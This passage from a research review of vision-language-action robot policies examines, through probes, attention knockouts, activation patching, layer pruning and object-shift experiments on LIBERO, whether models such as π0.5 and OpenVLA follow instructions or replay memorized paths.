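They also tested whether the information a probe can read steers the robot. From the 1,024 values in the expert's last layer, they picked the 20 that best distinguished four Goal tasks and overwrote them with values recorded during another task. For three of five task pairs, the robot still completed its own task every time, and for a fourth it did so in 67% of episodes. Overwriting all 1,024 values made it fail completely on four of the five pairs. So a probe can find goal information in values that hardly affect which task the robot does.

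### The instruction's share of the attention

*Encoded but Not in Control* also estimates how much of the action module's input comes from the instruction. Let $e_j$ be everything that an action token receives from token $j$ through attention, added up over all layers. The share of token $j$ is

$$s_j=\frac{\lVert e_j\rVert_2}{\sum_{j'}\lVert e_{j'}\rVert_2},$$

and the instruction's share is the sum over its tokens. The results, in per cent, were:

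| Policy | LIBERO | RoboTwin 2.0 | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 25.6–27.9 | about 1.7 | 9.7 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 18.5–23.4 | about 12 | 13.5 |

The paper calls these contributions weak, but it's unclear what would count as strong. *LA4VLA* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) notes that image tokens often outnumber instruction tokens by one to two orders of magnitude. If every token contributed equally, the instruction's share would be between about 1% and 9%, so a quarter is large by comparison.

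The share also doesn't track how much the text affects the robot's behaviour. Given a random sentence as its instruction, π0.5 lost about a third of its successes on both LIBERO-Object and RoboTwin, although the instruction's share was some 15 times larger on LIBERO. The LIBERO range is narrow, so if it covers all four suites, as it seems to, the share is about the same on Goal, where π0.5 follows swapped instructions, as on Object, where it mostly doesn't.

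In one π0.5 example, the researchers changed "tomato sauce" to "BBQ sauce" in the instruction and found that the attention from the target's name stayed on the tomato sauce, which the robot then picked up. This attention pattern fits the robot's error well, but it's a single case, and the researchers don't claim that the attention caused the choice.

### From grouping by target to grouping by scene

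The last of these measurements compares the instruction's vectors before and after fine-tuning. In a two-dimensional map of the 60 Object cases, π0.5's vectors clustered by named target before fine-tuning. Afterward, they still clustered by target in the first layer, but in the middle layers they clustered by scene. In the last layer they were more scattered, though still partly grouped by target.

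To put numbers on this, the researchers broke the vectors down into 12 components shared by both versions of the model. For each component they measured how much of its variation the scene explains ($R^2_S$), how much the target explains ($R^2_T$) and how much both explain together ($R^2_{ST}$). The part that only the scene can explain is

$$U_{\text{scene}}=R^2_{ST}-R^2_T,$$

and $U_{\text{target}}=R^2_{ST}-R^2_S$ is the part that only the target can explain. From the second layer on, fine-tuning raised $U_{\text{scene}}$ and lowered $U_{\text{target}}$ for all 12 components.

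This is the most suggestive of the four measurements because it concerns a change that happened during the training that tied each scene to one target. It is still only a correlation, because the paper compares a model before and after fine-tuning but doesn't compare fine-tuned models that follow swapped instructions with ones that don't. Adapting to new camera images might reorganize the vectors in the same way even in a policy that follows every instruction. The public versions of π0.5 whose results on Object swaps differ so much would make a good comparison.

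### Blocking the route from the words to the action

Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, prevented some tokens from attending to others and ran the robot with the damaged network. They blocked the exchange between image and text, the action tokens' access to the text, or their access to the image. Each score is the success rate, in per cent, over 200 episodes:

| Policy | Blocked | Goal | Spatial | Long | Object |
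|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | nothing | 96.0 | 98.5 | 93.5 | 99.5 |
| | image–text exchange | 11.5 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 71.5 |
| | action's access to text | 96.5 | 99.0 | 39.0 | 98.0 |
| | action's access to image | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | exchange and access to text | 10.5 | 70.5 | 71.5 | 46.0 |
| OpenVLA | nothing | 74.5 | 75.5 | 58.0 | 74.0 |
| | image–text exchange | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
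| | action's access to text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | action's access to image | 16.0 | 44.0 | 1.0 | 32.5 |

π0.5's action expert still completed 96.5% of Goal tasks with no access to the text. It could not have done this without information from the instruction, which most likely reached it through image tokens that had already taken it in from the text. This result seems to conflict with Shi and colleagues' conclusion that π0.5 relies mainly on a route from the image to the action, which limits the role of language.

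The second row supports this. When image and text couldn't exchange information, success on Goal fell to 11.5%, even though the action expert could still attend to the words. On Goal, Spatial and Object, blocking the exchange reduced success to about the same level as Xie and Alanwar measured when they gave π0.5 gibberish or a blank instruction.

If that is right, the attention shares above underestimate the instruction's influence in π0.5, because they count everything that arrives through an image token as visual.

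The Long scores fit less well. Blocking the exchange reduced success on Long to zero, but also blocking access to the text raised it to 71.5%. Perhaps the action expert badly handles text that hasn't been combined with the image. Shi and colleagues warn that a knockout shows only what the network needs under that intervention.

OpenVLA's zero success rates are harder to interpret because its text comes after the image in the sequence. The text tokens therefore also collect visual information, and cutting them off removes some of it. A robot that had lost only the instruction should still complete many Object tasks, so one that completes none has probably lost the ability to move properly.

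### Putting a missing instruction back

Grant and colleagues began their study of five VLA policies, including the older GR00T N1.5, by altering the instructions. They argue that the models encode the instruction but use it only when the scene leaves the goal unclear. In a larger run of their empty-instruction test, π0.5 succeeded in 31.6% of Object episodes and 5.8% of Goal episodes, which loosely fits this claim. SmolVLA's results don't fit it at all, because the model succeeded in 89.2% of Object episodes with the instruction and in none of 500 without it, although the scene shows the target.

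When told not to do the task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 episodes. Robot datasets contain almost no negations, so this is poor evidence about how it handles ordinary requests. In another test, changing the object's name in the instruction had no significant effect on where the gripper finished. But every Object task ends at the basket, so the gripper would finish in about the same place whichever item it picked up.

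Their strongest experiment intervened inside the network. They replaced the instruction with function words of the same length, so that the policy no longer knew the task. Then they altered one layer of the vision-language model, mostly at the instruction's positions, using vectors recorded with the true instruction. One kind of edit, a patch, overwrites the vectors with recorded averages. Another adds the average difference between the true instruction and the filler at each position. The table gives successes out of all episodes, on Goal for every policy except SmolVLA, which ran five Object tasks:

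| Condition | π0.5 | GR00T N1.5 | X-VLA | SmolVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true instruction | 139/150 | 91/100 | 86/90 | 46/50 | 30/30 |
| filler words | 12/150 | 3/100 | 2/90 | 0/50 | 6/30 |
| filler plus patch | 137/150 | – | – | 44/50 | – |
| filler plus difference | – | 93/100 | 50/90 | 26/50 | 8/30 |
| filler plus random change | 6/150 | 10/100 | 3/90 | 0/150 | 6/30 |
| filler plus another task's edit | 2/150 | 0/100 | 0/90 | 1/150 | 0/30 |

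For four of the five policies, the edit restored much or all of the lost success, while random changes of the same size did not. This is causal evidence that these vectors can select the task. In π0.5, adding a single direction at layer 2 produced 113 successes out of 150. Edits at layers 2 and 5 worked, but an earlier pilot at layers 9 and 13 failed. This agrees with the knockout results, since the image tokens may already carry information from the instruction by the middle layers.

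The edit always restored the task the policy would have done with its normal instruction, and there was no competing instruction to override. Nobody has yet used the edit to make a policy pick up a different item in an Object scene, which is where policies fail.

A better-known result from the same paper is less informative about language. The researchers recorded activations from the action expert's last two layers during one task and replayed them during another. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, π0.5's movements resembled the recorded task more than the assigned one. The figure was 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T. On a real arm, π0.5 switched to the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other.

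Grant and colleagues take this to support the view that the scene determines which movement the robot makes. But the expert's last layer feeds almost directly into the motor commands, so overwriting it would almost certainly make the robot repeat the recording, whatever normally determines its task.

### Keeping the instruction and changing the image

Most tests change the words and keep the image, but Lin and colleagues kept the instruction and the robot's state fixed and changed the image, with 100 cases per condition. They built their policy on a vision-language model with one billion parameters and trained it on short movements in a single direction, such as "lower the object downward toward the target". The alignment rate is the share of predictions that went in the instructed direction rather than the opposite one, so guessing would give 0.5. The cosine compares the predicted movement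 with the demonstrated one, and 1 is a perfect match.

| Image | Alignment rate | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| the one recorded with the instruction | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| none | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| another image from the same scene | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| one from a movement in the opposite direction | 0.35 | 0.03 |

With the instruction alone, the predictions were little better than chance here, even though "downward" can be understood without an image. When the image conflicted with the instruction, the predictions went the wrong way about two times out of three. The pattern is the same as on Object, but lack of skill is hardly an issue here because the policy had practised both directions.

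Policies follow swapped instructions well on Goal, so Lin and colleagues' conclusion that standard training doesn't robustly ground actions in language is too broad. In their training data, a policy could probably infer the direction from the image alone, just as it can infer the target from an Object scene. A missing image, or one that doesn't match the robot's state, is also an unfamiliar input that could disrupt any policy.

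### Removing most of the language model

Perhaps the language part of a policy is simply doing very little. Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Drop-Then-Recovery*, deleted whole layers from one part of a policy at a time and then fine-tuned what was left on LIBERO. Average success, in per cent, was:

| Policy | Layers kept | Language | Vision | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT (95.0 intact) | half | 98.3 | 83.9 | 94.5 |
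| | two | 95.1 | 80.2 | 89.0 |
| π0.5 (91.7 intact) | half | 93.3 | 80.8 | 93.2 |
| | two | 91.0 | 62.4 | 26.2 |

OpenVLA-OFT did as well with two of its 32 language-model layers as with all of them. (For this policy, "action" layers means a narrower action module, since it has no stack of layers to remove.)

With two layers left, OpenVLA-OFT still scored 95.4% on Goal and π0.5 scored 90.6%, so both were still using the instruction to choose among ten tasks. The result therefore does not prove that the policies don't need language, only that telling ten familiar sentences apart doesn't take a deep network. Sun and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks require little language understanding.

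Fine-tuning also matters. Removing eight layers from an already trained OpenVLA-OFT without retraining it reduced success on Goal from 98% to 18%, so the trained policy was using layers that a retrained one could do without.

The language layers also process image tokens. On LIBERO-Plus, removing half of π0.5's language layers lowered its score by 5.1 points when the instructions were reworded, but by 10.6 points when the robot started in a different pose. Sun and colleagues didn't test whether the shortened policies follow swapped instructions on Object.

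### Where the influence is lost

On Goal the instruction isn't lost, and for four policies there is causal evidence that vectors in the vision-language model carry it. For π0.5, the knockouts also suggest that it passes through the image tokens. None of the interventions shows where the instruction is overridden on Object.

When Zhang, Li and colleagues changed the item named in the instruction, π0.5 usually went to where the newly named item had stood in training. The name must have reached the action expert in those runs, so the failure was in linking it to the item's current position. OpenVLA-OFT always went to the original target's place, so the instruction may lose its influence earlier in that policy, and one explanation may not fit both.

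The attention shares and the grouping by scene occur alongside the failure, but neither has been shown to cause it. The attention-shifting method of Zhang, Zhu and colleagues comes closest to a causal test, but it does not establish what the robot did instead of the original task. A direct test would be to repeat Grant and colleagues' edit in an Object scene, using vectors recorded for a different item on the table, and check which item the robot reaches for. In π0.5, the edit would probably have to include the image tokens.

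## Moved and missing objects: replayed path or pursued target

While the target stands in its usual place, a replayed path and a pursued target lead to the same grasp. Several groups therefore kept the instruction and changed the objects. The two explanations then predict different things:

| Change to the target | Replayed path | Pursued target |
|---|---|---|
| shifted | gripper closes at the old place | gripper follows the object |
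| exchanged with another object | takes the other object | goes to the target's new position |
| replaced by another object | takes the substitute | leaves the substitute alone |
| removed | closes on empty air | doesn't grasp |

The instruction still names the usual object in all of these tests, so the tests cannot distinguish a goal fixed by the scene from one set by the instruction. Shifting the target is the fairest test. When the target is gone, the policy should not grasp anything, but the demonstrations never show this, so even a policy that normally looks for the bottle might grasp at something.

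### The salad dressing replaced, removed and displaced

In the scene from their nonsense test, Zhou and colleagues put alphabet soup where the salad dressing usually stands, and the arm took the soup. When they removed the dressing bottle, the arm still made its grasping motion at the empty place. They infer that the policy doesn't check whether an object is there before it acts.

Like the nonsense test, these results are pictures from one scene, without counts. The grasp at the empty place is better evidence for a replayed path, because nothing there could have attracted the gripper. The soup case is more ambiguous because a policy might have learned to take whatever stands at the usual place, and such a policy could still follow an object that moves a little.

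Zhou and colleagues also moved the target by increasing distances. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely beyond 0.2 units, while π0.5 kept some success up to about 0.4. LIBERO measures positions in metres, so these limits would be 20 and 40 cm if the paper uses the simulator's units. Zhou and colleagues write that even small offsets send the arm to the "original, memorized location", but this fits poorly with those limits. A gripper that closes at the old location would miss a bottle 10 cm away, so any success at 10 to 20 cm must come from an arm that adjusted its path.

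In LIBERO-PRO's standard position test, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of Goal episodes and the other two policies in none. The fault that kept old instructions in place shouldn't affect this result, because the test doesn't change the instruction. *Direct Action-Head Injection of A Grounded 3D Point* (2026) also reports that π0.5 did best under LIBERO-PRO's position changes, with 47.0% success for its own fine-tuned version, 5.9% for π0 and 0.0% for OpenVLA.

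### OpenVLA at trained and untrained places

Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Is OpenVLA Truly Robust?*, mapped where the original OpenVLA can pick things up. In Object training, targets stand in one of two places, 22 cm apart. The researchers tested the target in those two places and in the scene's four other item positions, first with the other five items present and then alone. They also tested the target alone in four new places. They ran ten trials for each combination of task and place.

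OpenVLA succeeded only at the two trained positions, and in no more than half of the trials at either one. It failed every time at the other eight, although one of them was only about 7 cm from a trained position, based on the coordinates. The arm immediately moved toward one of the two trained positions, apparently chosen at random, and didn't correct its course. Removing the other items made almost no difference.

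This is the clearest case of a replayed path in these studies, but the 50% ceiling is odd. Shi and colleagues measured 74% for OpenVLA on ordinary Object tasks, which a policy choosing at random between two places couldn't reach. Pang and colleagues started each trial from a fresh reset instead of LIBERO's stored initial states, which slightly changes the positions of the objects, the basket and the arm. The paths still look memorized, but the reset may have removed whatever OpenVLA normally uses to choose between the two places.

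### Shifts that another policy can handle

A policy may also fail after a shift because the new position is awkward, for example when the bottle ends up against its neighbour. Ide and colleagues dealt with this in November 2026 by keeping only shifts that a different policy could handle.

Measurements of LIBERO's Object tasks show that the target's starting position varies little. In six of the ten tasks, the target is in exactly the same spot in all 50 standard initial states, and in the other four its position varies by at most 1.9 cm. In the demonstrations, the target starts within 5 mm of the same positions, so the standard score hardly tests whether a policy can find the object.

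Ide and colleagues moved the target by 4, 8 or 12 cm and left everything else in place. Five shifts for each of the ten tasks gave 50 conditions of 60 episodes each. They kept the 27 conditions in which VLA-JEPA succeeded at least 75% of the time. The table shows the success rates of five other policies, in per cent. The default execution horizon is 30 actions for X-VLA and 50 for the rest.

| Policy | Standard positions, horizon 10 | Shifted, horizon 10 | Shifted, default horizon |
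|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.2 | 89.5 | 40.2 |
| SmolVLA-LP | 98.5 | 61.0 | 16.4 |
| SmolVLA | 94.3 | 36.9 | 13.3 |
| X-VLA | 97.8 | 22.1 | 22.3 |
| π0 | 87.3 | 12.9 | 8.6 |

X-VLA and π0.5 score almost the same on the standard positions but 67 points apart on the shifted ones. The gap was the same size on another 45 shifts that VLA-JEPA could also handle, so it isn't specific to the first set of shifts.

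π0.5 succeeded in 89.5% of these episodes, which an arm repeating a fixed path couldn't do, so it must be adjusting to where the object is. X-VLA's low score fits a replayed path much better. With a horizon of ten, it succeeded in under 1% of episodes when the barbecue sauce moved. Its best result was 73.3% for the milk, where the only shift kept was 4 cm, perhaps small enough for the open gripper to enclose the carton without changing its path.

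But the scores record only success, so X-VLA may sometimes have reached the right position and failed to grasp the object. Unlike the other four policies, X-VLA predicts absolute gripper positions instead of changes from the current position. That could make it rely more on memorized coordinates, but Ide and colleagues don't test this.

### When the robot isn't looking

With its default horizon of 50 actions, π0.5 succeeded in 40.2% of shifted episodes (last column of the table), less than half its score with a horizon of ten. LIBERO runs at 20 actions per second, so the arm moves for 2.5 seconds between images at the longer horizon and half a second at the shorter one. When the ketchup moved, success was 10.0% at the longer horizon and 75.0% at the shorter one. For the chocolate pudding, it was 26.7% and 99.6%.

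π0.5 has the same weights at the short and long execution horizons. Its first image shows the shifted object, but the movement it plans from that image often isn't accurate enough, and at the long horizon the next image comes too late to correct it. Part of what looks like replay in π0.5 is therefore due to the long gap between images.

This explanation doesn't extend to every policy. A shorter horizon raised π0's score on shifted objects by only four points and left X-VLA's unchanged.

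### How further training narrows a policy

π0.5's ability to follow a shifted object is also easy to lose. Ide and colleagues trained the LIBERO checkpoint further on one task at a time, using 200 demonstrations by a scripted controller. Every demonstration began with the target in a standard position. On the tomato sauce task, success from standard positions stayed at 100%, while success after a shift fell from 93.3% to 34.7%. On the chocolate pudding task, it fell from 97.1% to 6.8%.

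Demonstrations by people did much less damage, lowering success after a shift by 6.6 points on average over the ten tasks. The scripted movements never rotate the gripper and are probably more alike than human ones. This could matter because of how π0.5 learns. In flow matching, training mixes a demonstrated movement $a$ with random noise $a_0$ to give $a_t=(1-t)a_0+ta$, and the network predicts the direction from the noise to the movement. As Chen and colleagues write it, the prediction with the lowest squared error is

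$$v^*(a_t,t\mid s,\ell)=\mathbb{E}\big[a-a_0\mid a_t,t,s,\ell\big],$$

where $s$ is the observed scene and $\ell$ the instruction. If all demonstrations for an instruction follow nearly the same path, this average hardly depends on the scene. A network that disregards the exact position of the bottle then fits the data almost as well as one that uses it.

If narrow data is the cause, demonstrations that pair one instruction with different positions should help. Chen and colleagues created these by mirroring LIBERO scenes and the movements in them, then trained on each original together with its mirrored copy. π0.5's average success after LIBERO-PRO's position swaps rose from 36% to 59%. On a real UR5e arm, success at unseen positions rose from 3 of 40 trials to 35 of 40, with 400 demonstrations in both cases.

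More variety doesn't always help. The first attempt on the Object suite mirrored the scenes front to back, which left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on ordinary Object tasks fell from 94% to 24%, probably because the policy couldn't tell which of two movements a scene required.

### A remembered place with visual correction

In another experiment by Chen and colleagues, π0.5 followed an Object target that they shifted by 10 cm, but when they swapped the target with another item, it often went to the target's old place. They then combined the two changes, putting the wrong item slightly away from the target's old place. In all nine trials, π0.5 followed the wrong item to its displaced position, which fits neither a fixed path nor a pursued target.

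An arm moving to fixed coordinates would have missed that item, and a policy targeting the named object would have moved the arm elsewhere. The simplest explanation is that π0.5 moves the arm to a memorized area and then uses the camera to grasp whatever is there. There were only nine trials, but other experiments also suggest this.

*VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (2025) had found a similar link between names and places in π0. In one test, orange juice stood in the wine bottle's usual place and the bottle was elsewhere. π0 picked up the orange juice when given text representations from a wine bottle instruction. It succeeded in 85% of episodes across four tasks of this kind. The paper concludes that for π0, "cream cheese" refers to whatever stands where the cream cheese stood in training.

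### How an instruction can trigger a reach

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, the most detailed study of this link, Zhang, Li and colleagues swapped the positions of the requested item and another item in five Object scenes, kept the instruction the same, and recorded where the gripper first closed. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA, π0, π0-FAST and TurboVLA went to the requested item's old position in 796 of 800 episodes and never closed on the item itself. π0.5 went to the old position in 121 of 200 episodes and to the moved item in 42.

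Either the scene or the instruction could have sent the arm to the old place. A test with swapped instructions separates the two. π0 went to the usual place of the object named in the new instruction, while OpenVLA-OFT went to the usual place of the scene's original target. TurboVLA behaved like OpenVLA-OFT in all 100 episodes, and SmolVLA did so in 167 of 200. π0-FAST behaved like π0 in 191 of 200.

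The π policies therefore do use the instruction, but a new object name sends the arm to a memorized location. This matters for fixes such as the steering method from *When Vision Overrides Language*, which strengthens the whole instruction and should help a policy that underuses it. When Zhang, Li and colleagues applied the method to π0.5, however, the arm reached for the moved alphabet soup in only 5 of 50 episodes, down from 21. The gripper mostly closed on the butter, which now stood in the soup's old place.

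To find out how one instruction can do this, they blocked parts of π0.5's attention, as Shi and colleagues had done with objects in their usual places. The table counts outcomes in 200 episodes with swapped objects. The first column excludes two tasks in which the moved item happened to be at the other trained location, so the number of task completions can be higher than the count in that column.

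| Blocked | Closed on the moved item | Closed at its old place | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| image tokens' access to the instruction | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| action expert's direct access | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The same instruction therefore helps π0.5 find the item through the image tokens while also drawing the arm to the item's old place through the direct route. When every item was in its usual place, π0.5 still got 199 of 200 first grasps right with the direct route blocked, so an ordinary test wouldn't reveal this conflict.

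The researchers also sent one instruction through the image tokens and a different one through the direct route. In the orange juice scene, when the direct route carried another item's instruction, 16 of 50 first grasps went to that item's old place. None went there when the direct route carried the scene's own instruction or no instruction. This is the most direct evidence that words alone can trigger a learned reach, though the same test showed no such effect in the soup scene, the only other one tested.

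The two routes aren't fully separate, because the instruction tokens that the action expert uses also contain information from the image. The account also doesn't apply to π0, which went to the old place in 198 of 200 episodes even with the direct route blocked. A difference in perception may explain this. In π0.5, attention from an object's name to the moved object is 6.4 times the image average, while in π0 it stays below the average.

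Zhang, Li and colleagues then used the two effects to correct π0.5 without retraining it. If $v$ is the movement direction that the policy computes, $v_g$ the part that depends on the object names reaching the image tokens, and $v_d$ the part that depends on the direct route, their method uses

$$\tilde v=v+5\,v_g-v_d.$$

With the correction, first grasps on the moved item rose from 22.0% to 52.6% over all ten Object tasks with exchanged items, and task success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. Average success on ordinary LIBERO tasks fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%. In some of its failures, therefore, π0.5 could already locate the object and pick it up. The correction did not help with the barbecue sauce, whose name doesn't direct the policy's attention to the right bottle.

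How far the objects moved helps reconcile these failures with the 89.5% that Ide and colleagues measured. When Zhang, Li and colleagues put items from the Object suite in new places, the unmodified π0.5 reached 179 of 200 that had moved less than 20 cm, 16 of 143 that had moved 20 to 30 cm, and none of 246 that had moved further. Ide and colleagues shifted objects by at most 12 cm, while LIBERO-PRO's exchanges move an Object target by 18 to 38 cm. The number of actions carried out between images doesn't explain these failures, since π0.5 carried out only five.

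### Observations and hypotheses by policy

These results all come from simulated LIBERO scenes. "Small shifts" are those of 4 to 12 cm, run with a horizon of ten.

| Policy | Observation | Hypothesis it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | succeeds at two trained places and at none of eight others | memorized trajectory |
| OpenVLA-OFT | goes to the old place after an exchange, and to the scene's usual place after a swapped instruction | memorized trajectory, selected by the scene |
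| X-VLA | succeeds in 22% of episodes after small shifts, with little effect from the horizon | probably memorized trajectory |
| SmolVLA | succeeds in 37% after small shifts, but always goes to the old place after an exchange | remembered place, selected mostly by the scene, with some visual correction |
| π0 | succeeds in 13% after small shifts, and goes to the named item's old place | memorized trajectory, selected by the instruction |
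| π0.5 | succeeds in 90% after small shifts | pursued target, or a remembered place with visual correction |
| π0.5 | after an exchange, goes to the old place in 121 of 200 episodes and to the moved item in 42 | remembered place selected by the instruction, competing with an instruction-set goal |
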